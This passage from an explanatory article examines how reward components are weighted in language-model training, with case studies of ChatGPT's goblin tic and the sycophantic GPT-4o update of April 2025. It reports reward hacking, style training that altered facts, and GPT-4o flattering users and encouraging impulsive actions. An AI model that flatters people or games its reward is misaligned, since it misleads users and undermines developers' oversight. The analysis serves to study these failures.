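Dividing by 0.01 turns small differences into large ones. With only two levels and similarities of 0.52 and 0.50, the closer level would get a share of 0.88.

Consistency is the content objective. For each token in the output, the program finds the most similar token in the original, then averages these similarities. An invented detail lowers the average because nothing in the original matches it. The program doesn't check whether each part of the original appears in the output, so leaving out a detail may not lower the average. In one example, the original review says that a restaurant is always busy, and the versions for middle school and high school leave this out.

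Gu and colleagues ranked the components by importance instead of searching for the best weights. They put overall style first, word choice second and consistency last, because preserving meaning was not the main focus of their study. They did not train a version without the consistency component, so its effect is unknown.

The table shows how far the outputs were from the target on average, in Flesch points for readability and in stars for sentiment. Overlap is ROUGE-L, a percentage based on the longest sequence of words that the output shares with the original.

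| Training | Readability miss | Overlap | Sentiment miss | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 8.81 | 60.5 | 0.223 | 45.2 |
| Sentence style and consistency | 6.39 | 59.0 | 0.218 | 48.2 |
| Lexical style and consistency | 5.55 | 57.0 | 0.220 | 48.0 |
| All three components | 5.86 | 58.3 | 0.224 | 47.8 |

The last sentiment figure corrects the 0.219 that Gu and colleagues report. They list a miss of 0.037 for very positive reviews, but the average rating of 4.937 is 0.063 below the target of 5. With the correction, the full reward came no closer to the requested ratings than fine-tuning did. The paper's main measure, the average of the two style components, rose from 0.43 to 0.45, but training had optimized those components directly.

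The model came closest to the target readability without the sentence component, even though that component had the largest weight and used the same Flesch formula as the test. Gu and colleagues explain that difficult words and difficult sentences tend to occur together, which makes the sentence component redundant.

Ranking components by importance is reliable only if their scores vary by similar amounts. Otherwise, the component whose scores vary most can dominate the combined reward whatever its rank, as in the Japanese translation experiment.

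### Weights fitted to people's judgements

Assistant developers can estimate weights from data. HelpSteer2, a dataset that Nvidia released in 2024, contains separate ratings of each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model that predicts these five ratings still needs weights to turn them into one number. One way to find them is to collect pairs of responses, record which one people preferred, and fit the Bradley–Terry model with the weighted sum as the score:

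log-odds that people prefer response 1 = w₁ × difference in helpfulness + … + w₅ × difference in verbosity

The weight on verbosity can be negative even if people usually choose longer answers. Longer answers may win because they are more helpful and correct, which the other ratings already measure. The verbosity weight then reflects only how people react to extra length when the other ratings are equal.

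Suppose the fit gives helpfulness a weight of 0.5, correctness 1 and verbosity −0.5. (These numbers are made up for the example.) The longer of two answers scores 0.3 higher for helpfulness, 0.2 higher for correctness and 1.5 higher for verbosity, and the other ratings are equal. Its lead is

0.5 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.40

The longer answer is more helpful and more accurate, but it scores lower than the shorter one, and the model predicts that people would choose it 40% of the time. It would score higher than the shorter one if the difference in verbosity were below 0.7.

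Using fitted weights assumes that the assistant's users want the same things as the people who made the choices, that these preferences stay the same, and that the trained policy writes responses like those in the data. A fixed negative weight on verbosity gives the same credit for each equal reduction, even when the response becomes less verbose than any that people compared. If two ratings nearly always rise together, as helpfulness and correctness may, the data contain little information about how to divide the weight between them.

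In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues studied reward models that rate responses on several safety rules. They found that rules with high *entropy*, meaning ratings spread more evenly over the scale, tended to be worse at identifying the response people preferred, so they use entropy to guide how they combine the ratings. This suggests that a component with widely spread scores may deserve less weight, the opposite of Jiang and colleagues' rule for mathematics training.

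### Weights that favour the weaker style

In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, De Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) let the weights depend on the response. They trained Llama 2 7B with PPO to continue four-word prompts in two styles at once, such as negative and informal. A separate classifier scored each style.

The program weights each style by the size of a gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the classifier's output would reduce its error on the requested style:

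weight of style i = size of gradient i / sum of all the gradient sizes

R = weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂

Let p be the probability that a classifier gives to the requested style. If we take the gradient with respect to the classifier's raw scores, its size is proportional to 1 − p, so the style with the lower p gets more weight. Suppose a response scores 0.9 for negativity and 0.6 for informality. The gradients are in the ratio 0.1 to 0.4, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and the reward is 0.66. A response that scores 0.75 for both styles gets a reward of 0.75. With equal weights, both responses would get 0.75.

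The same formula gives the three responses from the first section rewards of 0.28 for A (accurate but hard to read), 0.50 for B (the compromise) and 0.20 for C (easy to read but mostly wrong). B has the highest reward, as it does when the scores are multiplied. Because the weights change with each response, the total is not an ordinary weighted sum, and it can be highest for a compromise that would not rank first under any fixed weights.

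The formula also has a flaw, which is that the reward can fall when one style improves. If one style stays at 0.2 while the other improves from 0.7 to 1.0, the reward falls from 0.34 to 0.20, because nearly all the weight moves to the weak style. The paper gives a second version, in which a style with p above 0.5 adds its weight times 1 − p. That version would give a barely informal response more credit than a clearly informal one.

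De Langis and colleagues compared their method with four rewards that weight the styles equally. The table shows the share of 2,000 test outputs that the classifiers found to have both requested styles.

| Reward | Negative and informal | Negative and formal |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 38.5% | 10.9% |
| Probabilities adjusted for overconfidence | 19.0% | 13.3% |
| Raw scores | 52.7% | 16.4% |
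| Pass or fail (+1 or −1) | 56.8% | 38.9% |
| Gradient weights | 60.3% | 37.5% |

Gradient weighting did much better than equal weights on the same probabilities. But a simple pass/fail reward with equal weights came within 3.5 percentage points of it for negative, informal text and did slightly better for negative, formal text, so most of the gain did not require adaptive weights. De Langis and colleagues did not test unequal fixed weights, so a well-chosen fixed pair might also have matched their method.

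The same classifiers provided the reward and the test results. To check the results, de Langis and colleagues asked three people to compare outputs for 100 prompts. The raters preferred gradient weighting to raw scores for both style and naturalness. This comparison did not include the pass/fail reward, the closest competitor.

Gradient weighting relies on the classifiers being comparable, so that equal probabilities mean equally strong styles. The sentiment and formality classifiers each had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.90, but the emotion classifier reached only 0.53. If the emotion classifier fails to recognize a requested emotion that is clearly present in the text, the method gives that emotion extra weight.

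Adding a third style can also weaken control over the first two. When de Langis and colleagues added emotional neutrality to positive and formal text, neutral outputs rose from 28% to 47%, but positive outputs fell from 85% to 69% and formal ones from 76% to 56%. Adding irony instead of neutrality caused no such loss.

The reference model also limits the effect of the weights. Before training, 35% of Llama 2's outputs were both positive and formal, but only 7% were negative and formal. Training with gradient weights raised these shares to 70% and 37.5%. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty makes it harder to train the model toward combinations that the original model rarely produces.

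No component of the reward measured content, and some facts changed along with the style. On a sample of 60 Wikipedia prompts, the trained models altered about 12% of the claims the original model got right and 65% of those it got wrong. For example, Llama 2 placed the city of Dwight in Illinois, while the model trained to write negative, formal text placed it in Michigan and the one trained to write negative, informal text placed it in Iowa.

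Weights can also change during training, with the same weights for every response at a given step. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* reports that adjusting weights this way consistently gave better trade-offs than its baselines.

### Setting a level instead of a weight

A designer may find it easier to state how much of a quality is enough than to say what one more point of it is worth. In constrained training, the designer sets a required average for a component, and the algorithm finds the weight that reaches it. A standard update rule is

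new weight = max(0, old weight + step size × (required average − current average))

Suppose the meaning-preservation score must average at least 0.7 and currently averages 0.6. With a step size of 0.5, an update at that level adds 0.05 to its weight. Once the average rises above 0.7, the weight falls, which gives the main objective more relative influence.

The same method can impose an upper limit on a component. The algorithm subtracts a weighted version of the component from the reward, and raises the weight while the component's average is above the limit. Constrained RLHF, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023, caps components such as METEOR, a measure of overlap with a reference text, at the level beyond which quality falls. An ordinary weighted sum would keep rewarding higher scores past that level.

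The designer has to find that point, which requires a quality measure more trustworthy than the components, since a flawed measure would lead to the wrong limit. The right limit may also differ between prompts, and it can change when the model or data changes.

A limit on an average score can still let individual readers get bad responses. In the first section's example with β = 0.1, requiring an average style score of 0.59 leads to the same policy as a style weight of 0.875, which gives the mostly wrong response C 44% of the time. To protect individual readers, the designer would need a minimum content score for each response, or a limit on how many responses may fall below it.

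### Predicting the result of a mixture

All these methods require a training run to find out what effect the weights have. *PoEM* (Product of Experts Mixing; Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) instead estimates that effect from policies already trained on other rewards (the *experts*).

The method uses the exact solution from the first section. For a policy π₁ trained on reward r₁ with a KL penalty, that solution implies

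log(π₁ / π_ref) = r₁/β + a term that depends only on the prompt

The left-hand side, the *log-ratio*, measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a response. If a new reward is α₁r₁ + α₂r₂, its ideal policy is therefore proportional to

π_ref × (π₁ / π_ref)^α₁ × (π₂ / π_ref)^α₂

Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.10, a policy trained for readability gives it 0.20, and one trained for accuracy gives it 0.05. With α₁ = 0.75 and α₂ = 0.25, the result is 0.10 × 2^0.75 × 0.5^0.25, or about 0.14, before rescaling so that the probabilities of all tokens add up to one. PoEM repeats this calculation each time it generates a token.

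Shi and colleagues had already combined policies by multiplying their probabilities in this way, with weights that the user supplied. PoEM can also estimate the weights when a developer has a new reward function but no formula that connects it to the old ones:

1. Sample several responses to each of a small set of prompts and score them with the new reward.
2. Subtract each prompt's average from the scores and from the experts' log-ratios, because terms that depend only on the prompt do not affect the ideal policy.
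3. Use linear regression to find the weights with which the log-ratios best predict the scores.
4. Check the prediction on responses left out of the regression. The share of the variation that it explains is the *coverage* score.
5. Combine the experts with these weights to generate text.

About 100 prompts with four responses each were enough to estimate most of the weights well. With only 25 prompts, the share of the reward gain that PoEM reproduced fell by 18 percentage points for experts trained with DPO and 26 points for those trained with GRPO.

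### Twenty style rewards and a length trade-off

For the main test, Hamidieh and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters, on 20 rewards that a program can compute. All 20 measure surface features, such as readability, sentence length, vocabulary diversity, repetition, markdown formatting, and the density of nouns, adverbs and modal verbs. The formality score is the average word length minus 10 times the rate of contractions and minus 5 times the rate of words such as "I" and "my". The concreteness score counts only numbers and capitalized words.

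They then made 32 mixtures of 2 to 16 rewards, put the rewards on a common scale, and trained a policy directly on each mixture for comparison. PoEM typically achieved 83% to 100% of the gain in reward from direct training. Part of the remaining difference is variation between training runs. On nine of the GRPO mixtures, PoEM's median error equalled that of a second run with a different random seed, although the second run was closer on six of the nine.

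These results depend on a correction for how GRPO and DPO treat the size of the reward. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a policy trained on a mixture of rewards moves about as far from the reference model as one trained on a single reward. PoEM averages the experts' log-ratios, which partly cancel. If four experts have equal weights and change the model in unrelated ways, their average log-ratio is half as large as each expert's own. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore multiply the average by 2 in that case. In other cases, they estimate the factor from the log-ratios.

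Hamidieh and colleagues tested PoEM on mathematics problems, with correctness as the content objective and length as the style objective. One expert learned to give correct answers and another to give short ones. The length reward was 1 for responses of up to 433 tokens and fell linearly to 0 at 866. They trained policies on three mixtures of the two rewards, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on correctness and the rest on length. For all three, PoEM predicted accuracy to within 1.3 percentage points and average length to within 15 tokens. The best single expert was off by as much as 10 percentage points in accuracy or 88 tokens in length.

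Such predictions would help with problems like the one Liu and colleagues met, where halving the weight on length barely changed the length of the responses. With two suitable experts, a developer could preview several weights without training a policy for each. The developer would still need a way to judge which of the predicted responses has the best trade-off.

PoEM was less accurate when models learned to call software tools. When brief reasoning had either of the two largest weights, PoEM predicted shorter reasoning than direct training produced. A weaker combination of the experts came closer to the trained policy but achieved a smaller share of that policy's reward.

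### New rewards and failures

PoEM can sometimes predict the result of training on a reward that is not a mixture of the old ones. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the log-ratios of the 20 GRPO experts varied in about half as many independent directions as the rewards did, so different rewards can change a policy in similar ways. For instance, training for long words and training for formal language may both make the model write fewer contractions.

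In one test, PoEM predicted the effect of training against an 8-billion-parameter reward model from five experts trained against smaller reward models of the same family. The prediction matched the reward gain from actual training and was closer to the trained policy than the policy from a second training run was. With nine experts trained against reward models from other developers, PoEM recovered less of the gain.

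They also removed one expert at a time and predicted it from the others. Three of the 23 predictions with high coverage, and 15 of the 27 with low coverage, achieved less than half the reward gain and were no closer to the trained policy than the reference model was. Combining the experts more strongly did not fix the failed predictions, because it cannot add a change that none of the experts has learned.

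No single coverage score works as a threshold for every group of reward models. For one group of four, the score was near zero, yet PoEM achieved more than half of the gain. These four models largely agreed with each other, so training on one also raised the scores from the others.

A similar reward does not guarantee similar text, so a developer who compares only reward scores could get a misleading preview of the writing. When PoEM mixed experts trained with DPO on fixed pairs of responses, it achieved most of the reward gain but was closer to the directly trained policy than the reference model was in only 13 of 32 cases. When it mixed GRPO experts, which learned from their own responses, it was closer in all 32.

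The method assumes that all the experts started from the same reference model and that training with a KL penalty brought them close to the ideal solution, but many real training runs use no such penalty. The language experiments used models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and short training runs, so it is unclear how well the predictions hold for large assistants.

The hardest failure to predict is reward hacking that the sampled responses do not contain. Suppose the combined experts use a trick in one response out of 10,000, and the new reward scores that response 1 point higher than the regression predicts. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of that response by exp(10), or about 22,000, relative to the others. If the prediction is otherwise exact, the trick then appears in 69% of responses. A sample of 400 responses from the combined experts has only a 4% chance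 of containing the trick, so the coverage score can be high while the preview omits the main effect of training. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge this risk and have not tested whether PoEM can predict such unintended effects.

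## ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality: a rewarded style that spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a style reward that went wrong in a deployed product. ChatGPT kept comparing things to goblins, gremlins and other creatures, and OpenAI traced the habit to the training of one optional personality.

ChatGPT let users choose its personality. The "Nerdy" option added a *system prompt*, instructions that the model reads before the user's message. The instructions were to act as an enthusiastic, playful mentor who uses humour to undercut pretension. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI gave responses written under this prompt an extra reward for matching the personality. OpenAI has not explained how it computed this style reward or how much weight it had.

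### Finding the source

The first signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the situation calls for. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. The check found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI published no absolute rates and did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

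The habit grew with GPT-5.4. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes examples that users reported, including the remark that "ovens are filthy little goblins". A second analysis found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. From these figures we can compare the average number of mentions per response:

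(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. This alone does not show that the reward caused the difference, because a prompt that asks for playful language could lead the model to mention goblins without any special training.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to examine responses the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared the scores of responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of responses that did not. Comparing within tasks avoids the distortion that differences between prompts caused in some length corrections. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

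That percentage shows the direction of the preference but not its size. A dataset counts the same whether mentioning goblins raises the score by 0.01 or by 0.5, but the size strongly affects training. Suppose one response in 1,000 mentions a goblin, the component has a weight of 1, and β is 0.1. A score increase of 0.1 would then raise the share of goblin responses to about 0.3%, and an increase of 0.5 would raise it to about 13%, according to the formula for the ideal policy in the first section.

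The comparison also doesn't show whether the word itself raised the score, because responses that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too. OpenAI could have tested this by changing "little goblin" to "little nuisance" in a response and scoring it again, but it reports no such test.

A reward can spread a word even if it ignores that word. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses, of which four are playful and score 1, and four are plain and score 0. Two of the playful ones mention goblins. All four playful responses receive an advantage of +1, so training also makes the two with goblins more likely. If every response became playful, the share with goblins would rise from 25% to about 50%. To go much further, the reward would have to prefer goblins to other kinds of playfulness. (OpenAI has not said which algorithm it used.)

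An earlier OpenAI model had a more extreme habit of this kind. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how a team there accidentally trained a GPT model too far on a reward for positive sentiment. The model steered every story towards a wedding party, whatever the prompt. One proposed explanation is that the sentiment predictor was weak and more confident about weddings than about other happy events.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

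OpenAI applied the reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, but creature words also became more common in responses written without that prompt. OpenAI found that their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions during training. For example, if mentions under the Nerdy prompt rose from 2 to 10 per 100 responses, an equal relative increase without the prompt could be from 2 to 10 per 10,000. The use of creature words can therefore spread to every kind of conversation while most mentions still occur under the Nerdy prompt.

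The style can spread because the same network writes the responses in both conditions, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt can also make it more likely after others. OpenAI concludes that the evidence as a whole suggests transfer from the Nerdy training, but something else in the same run could have raised both rates. The clearest test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they receive the Nerdy reward. OpenAI reports no such experiment.

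In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled study of how habits spread, although they used supervised fine-tuning instead of a reward. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on example responses that always included the word "goblin". They trained a separate copy of each model under each of 15 system prompts and tested it under the others. Including the copies they trained on three other behaviours, they had 120 models in total.

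How far the goblins spread depended on the prompt. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", they appeared under many other prompts as well. With some other prompts, they mostly stayed where the model had learned them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues measured the difference as

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

They also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal representation from its state with no system prompt. The farther a prompt moved it, the less the habit tended to spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The Nerdy prompt still describes a helpful mentor, so it may be close enough to ChatGPT's default for habits to spread easily. OpenAI has published no measurement that would confirm this.

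Zhao, Wu and colleagues also propose containing a habit by adding a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour under a reference persona. In a reinforcement learning experiment, this cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. An ordinary KL penalty, computed only on responses to the Nerdy prompt, would not directly measure changes under other prompts.

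### When generated text becomes training data

Developers often reuse a model's own responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes how this could strengthen a tic:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain the tic.
3. The model uses the tic more often in its training responses.
4. OpenAI adds some of these responses to the fine-tuning data.
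5. Fine-tuning makes the tic more likely again.

How much a habit grows in this loop depends on how developers select the responses. Suppose 1% of a model's responses mention goblins, and selecting by reward doubles that share in the fine-tuning data each round. If each new model copies the proportions in its data exactly, the share reaches 8% after three rounds. If the selection doesn't favor goblins, the share stays at 1%. Reusing responses can therefore preserve a habit even after developers remove the reward that created it.

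Reused responses could also spread the tic beyond the Nerdy personality. If developers drop the system prompt when they add a response to the general data, the model learns the tic as part of an ordinary answer. OpenAI does not say whether this happened. It found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data but does not say how many, so we cannot tell how much the loop contributed.

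In another experiment by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, models first learned the goblin habit with no system prompt and then learned it again under a different prompt. The narrowness of the habit fell from 63.5 to 4.8 percentage points. Much of this drop is unsurprising because the first round had already taught the models to mention goblins without the second prompt. But a first round of training also made later habits spread more widely when the two habits were different.

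### Remedies, and why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. For later training, it removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out examples with creature words. The search had also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a filter for every animal name would also have removed useful examples.

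After OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality, creature words became less common in responses from GPT-5.4 Thinking. This drop is weak evidence about the reward, because OpenAI had not retrained the model. If 2.5% of responses contain two-thirds of the mentions, replacing those responses with ordinary ones cuts the total by about 66% even if nothing else changes.

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did with that option off. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, so the changes to the reward and data came too late. Employees noticed the goblins when they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which bans mentioning a list of creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's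 query".

An instruction like this may only partly suppress a trained habit. Zhao, Wu and colleagues took a model that accepted none of the harmful requests in their test and fine-tuned it until it accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse then reduced acceptance to 26.2%. OpenAI has not published how often GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins with and without its instruction. OpenAI also changed the reward and the data together, so if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, it would be unclear which change had worked.

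OpenAI reports no loss of content quality from the goblins and notes that no sudden drop in a test score revealed the problem, but it does not describe testing whether the Nerdy reward affected accuracy. Other personality training has reduced accuracy. Wu and colleagues summarize an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) in which fine-tuning five models to sound warmer raised error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same.

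### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year earlier, a change to the reward had contributed to a more serious problem. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt two days later and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

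OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the company believed the update had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. But it attributes this loss to several changes together, including changes to memory and the use of newer data. OpenAI thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable responses. The company called this an early assessment and published no weights or separate training runs.

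A new reward component can reduce an old one's influence even if the old one's weight stays the same. Suppose the main reward scores a frank response 0.4 higher than an agreeable one, while the new user-feedback component and a second change each score the agreeable response 0.25 higher. Either change alone leaves the frank response ahead by 0.15, but together they put the agreeable response ahead by 0.10. OpenAI had tested many adjustments separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial.

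Several checks failed to stop the release:

- Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small group of users, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results.

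The A/B tests were also not independent of the new reward. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its measures in such tests, so a model trained to earn approval could do well on both the reward and the tests. Approval can be a misleading measure. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2026), summarized by Wu and colleagues, participants who received validating advice became less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it.

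In its first post about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. In the follow-up post, it said it would also add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow concerns about personality to block a launch. These changes would not necessarily catch a habit like mentioning goblins too often because, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, a test covers only the features that developers choose to measure. OpenAI counted creature words only after an employee had noticed them.

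### Later habits

Similar complaints continued after the goblin investigation. Punto Informatico's *Come riconoscere un testo scritto dall'AI, lo studio di Graphite* describes a comparison by Graphite, a marketing company, that covered newer models. Graphite gave models only summaries of 10,000 articles from before ChatGPT and asked them to write new articles. About 13,000 expressions were at least twice as common in the models' versions as in the originals.

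Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used the phrase "this matters" 116 times as often as the human writers. Such a ratio can be large because people rarely use the phrase, so it does not measure how often a reader would see it. Opus 5.5 used 99% fewer long dashes than its predecessor, Opus 5. It also avoided the familiar "it's not X, it's Y" but often wrote that something was "more than an X". Greg Druck of Graphite says when developers remove the most obvious tics, others appear, and the total stays about the same.

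That pattern resembles reward bias substitution, but Graphite compared only finished articles and had no access to the rewards or training data. Wu and colleagues reviewed evidence up to October 1, 2026, and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. They cite a 2024 study in which Juzek and Ward suggest preference training as a plausible source of overused words in scientific abstracts, though the mechanism remains unsettled.

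A fixed penalty on a tic could also make some writing worse. *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a preprint about sentences that reject one description in favour of a grander one. The preprint found early signs that models use this device too much in some genres and too little in others. Penalising it everywhere would push models further from human writing in the genres where they already use it too little.
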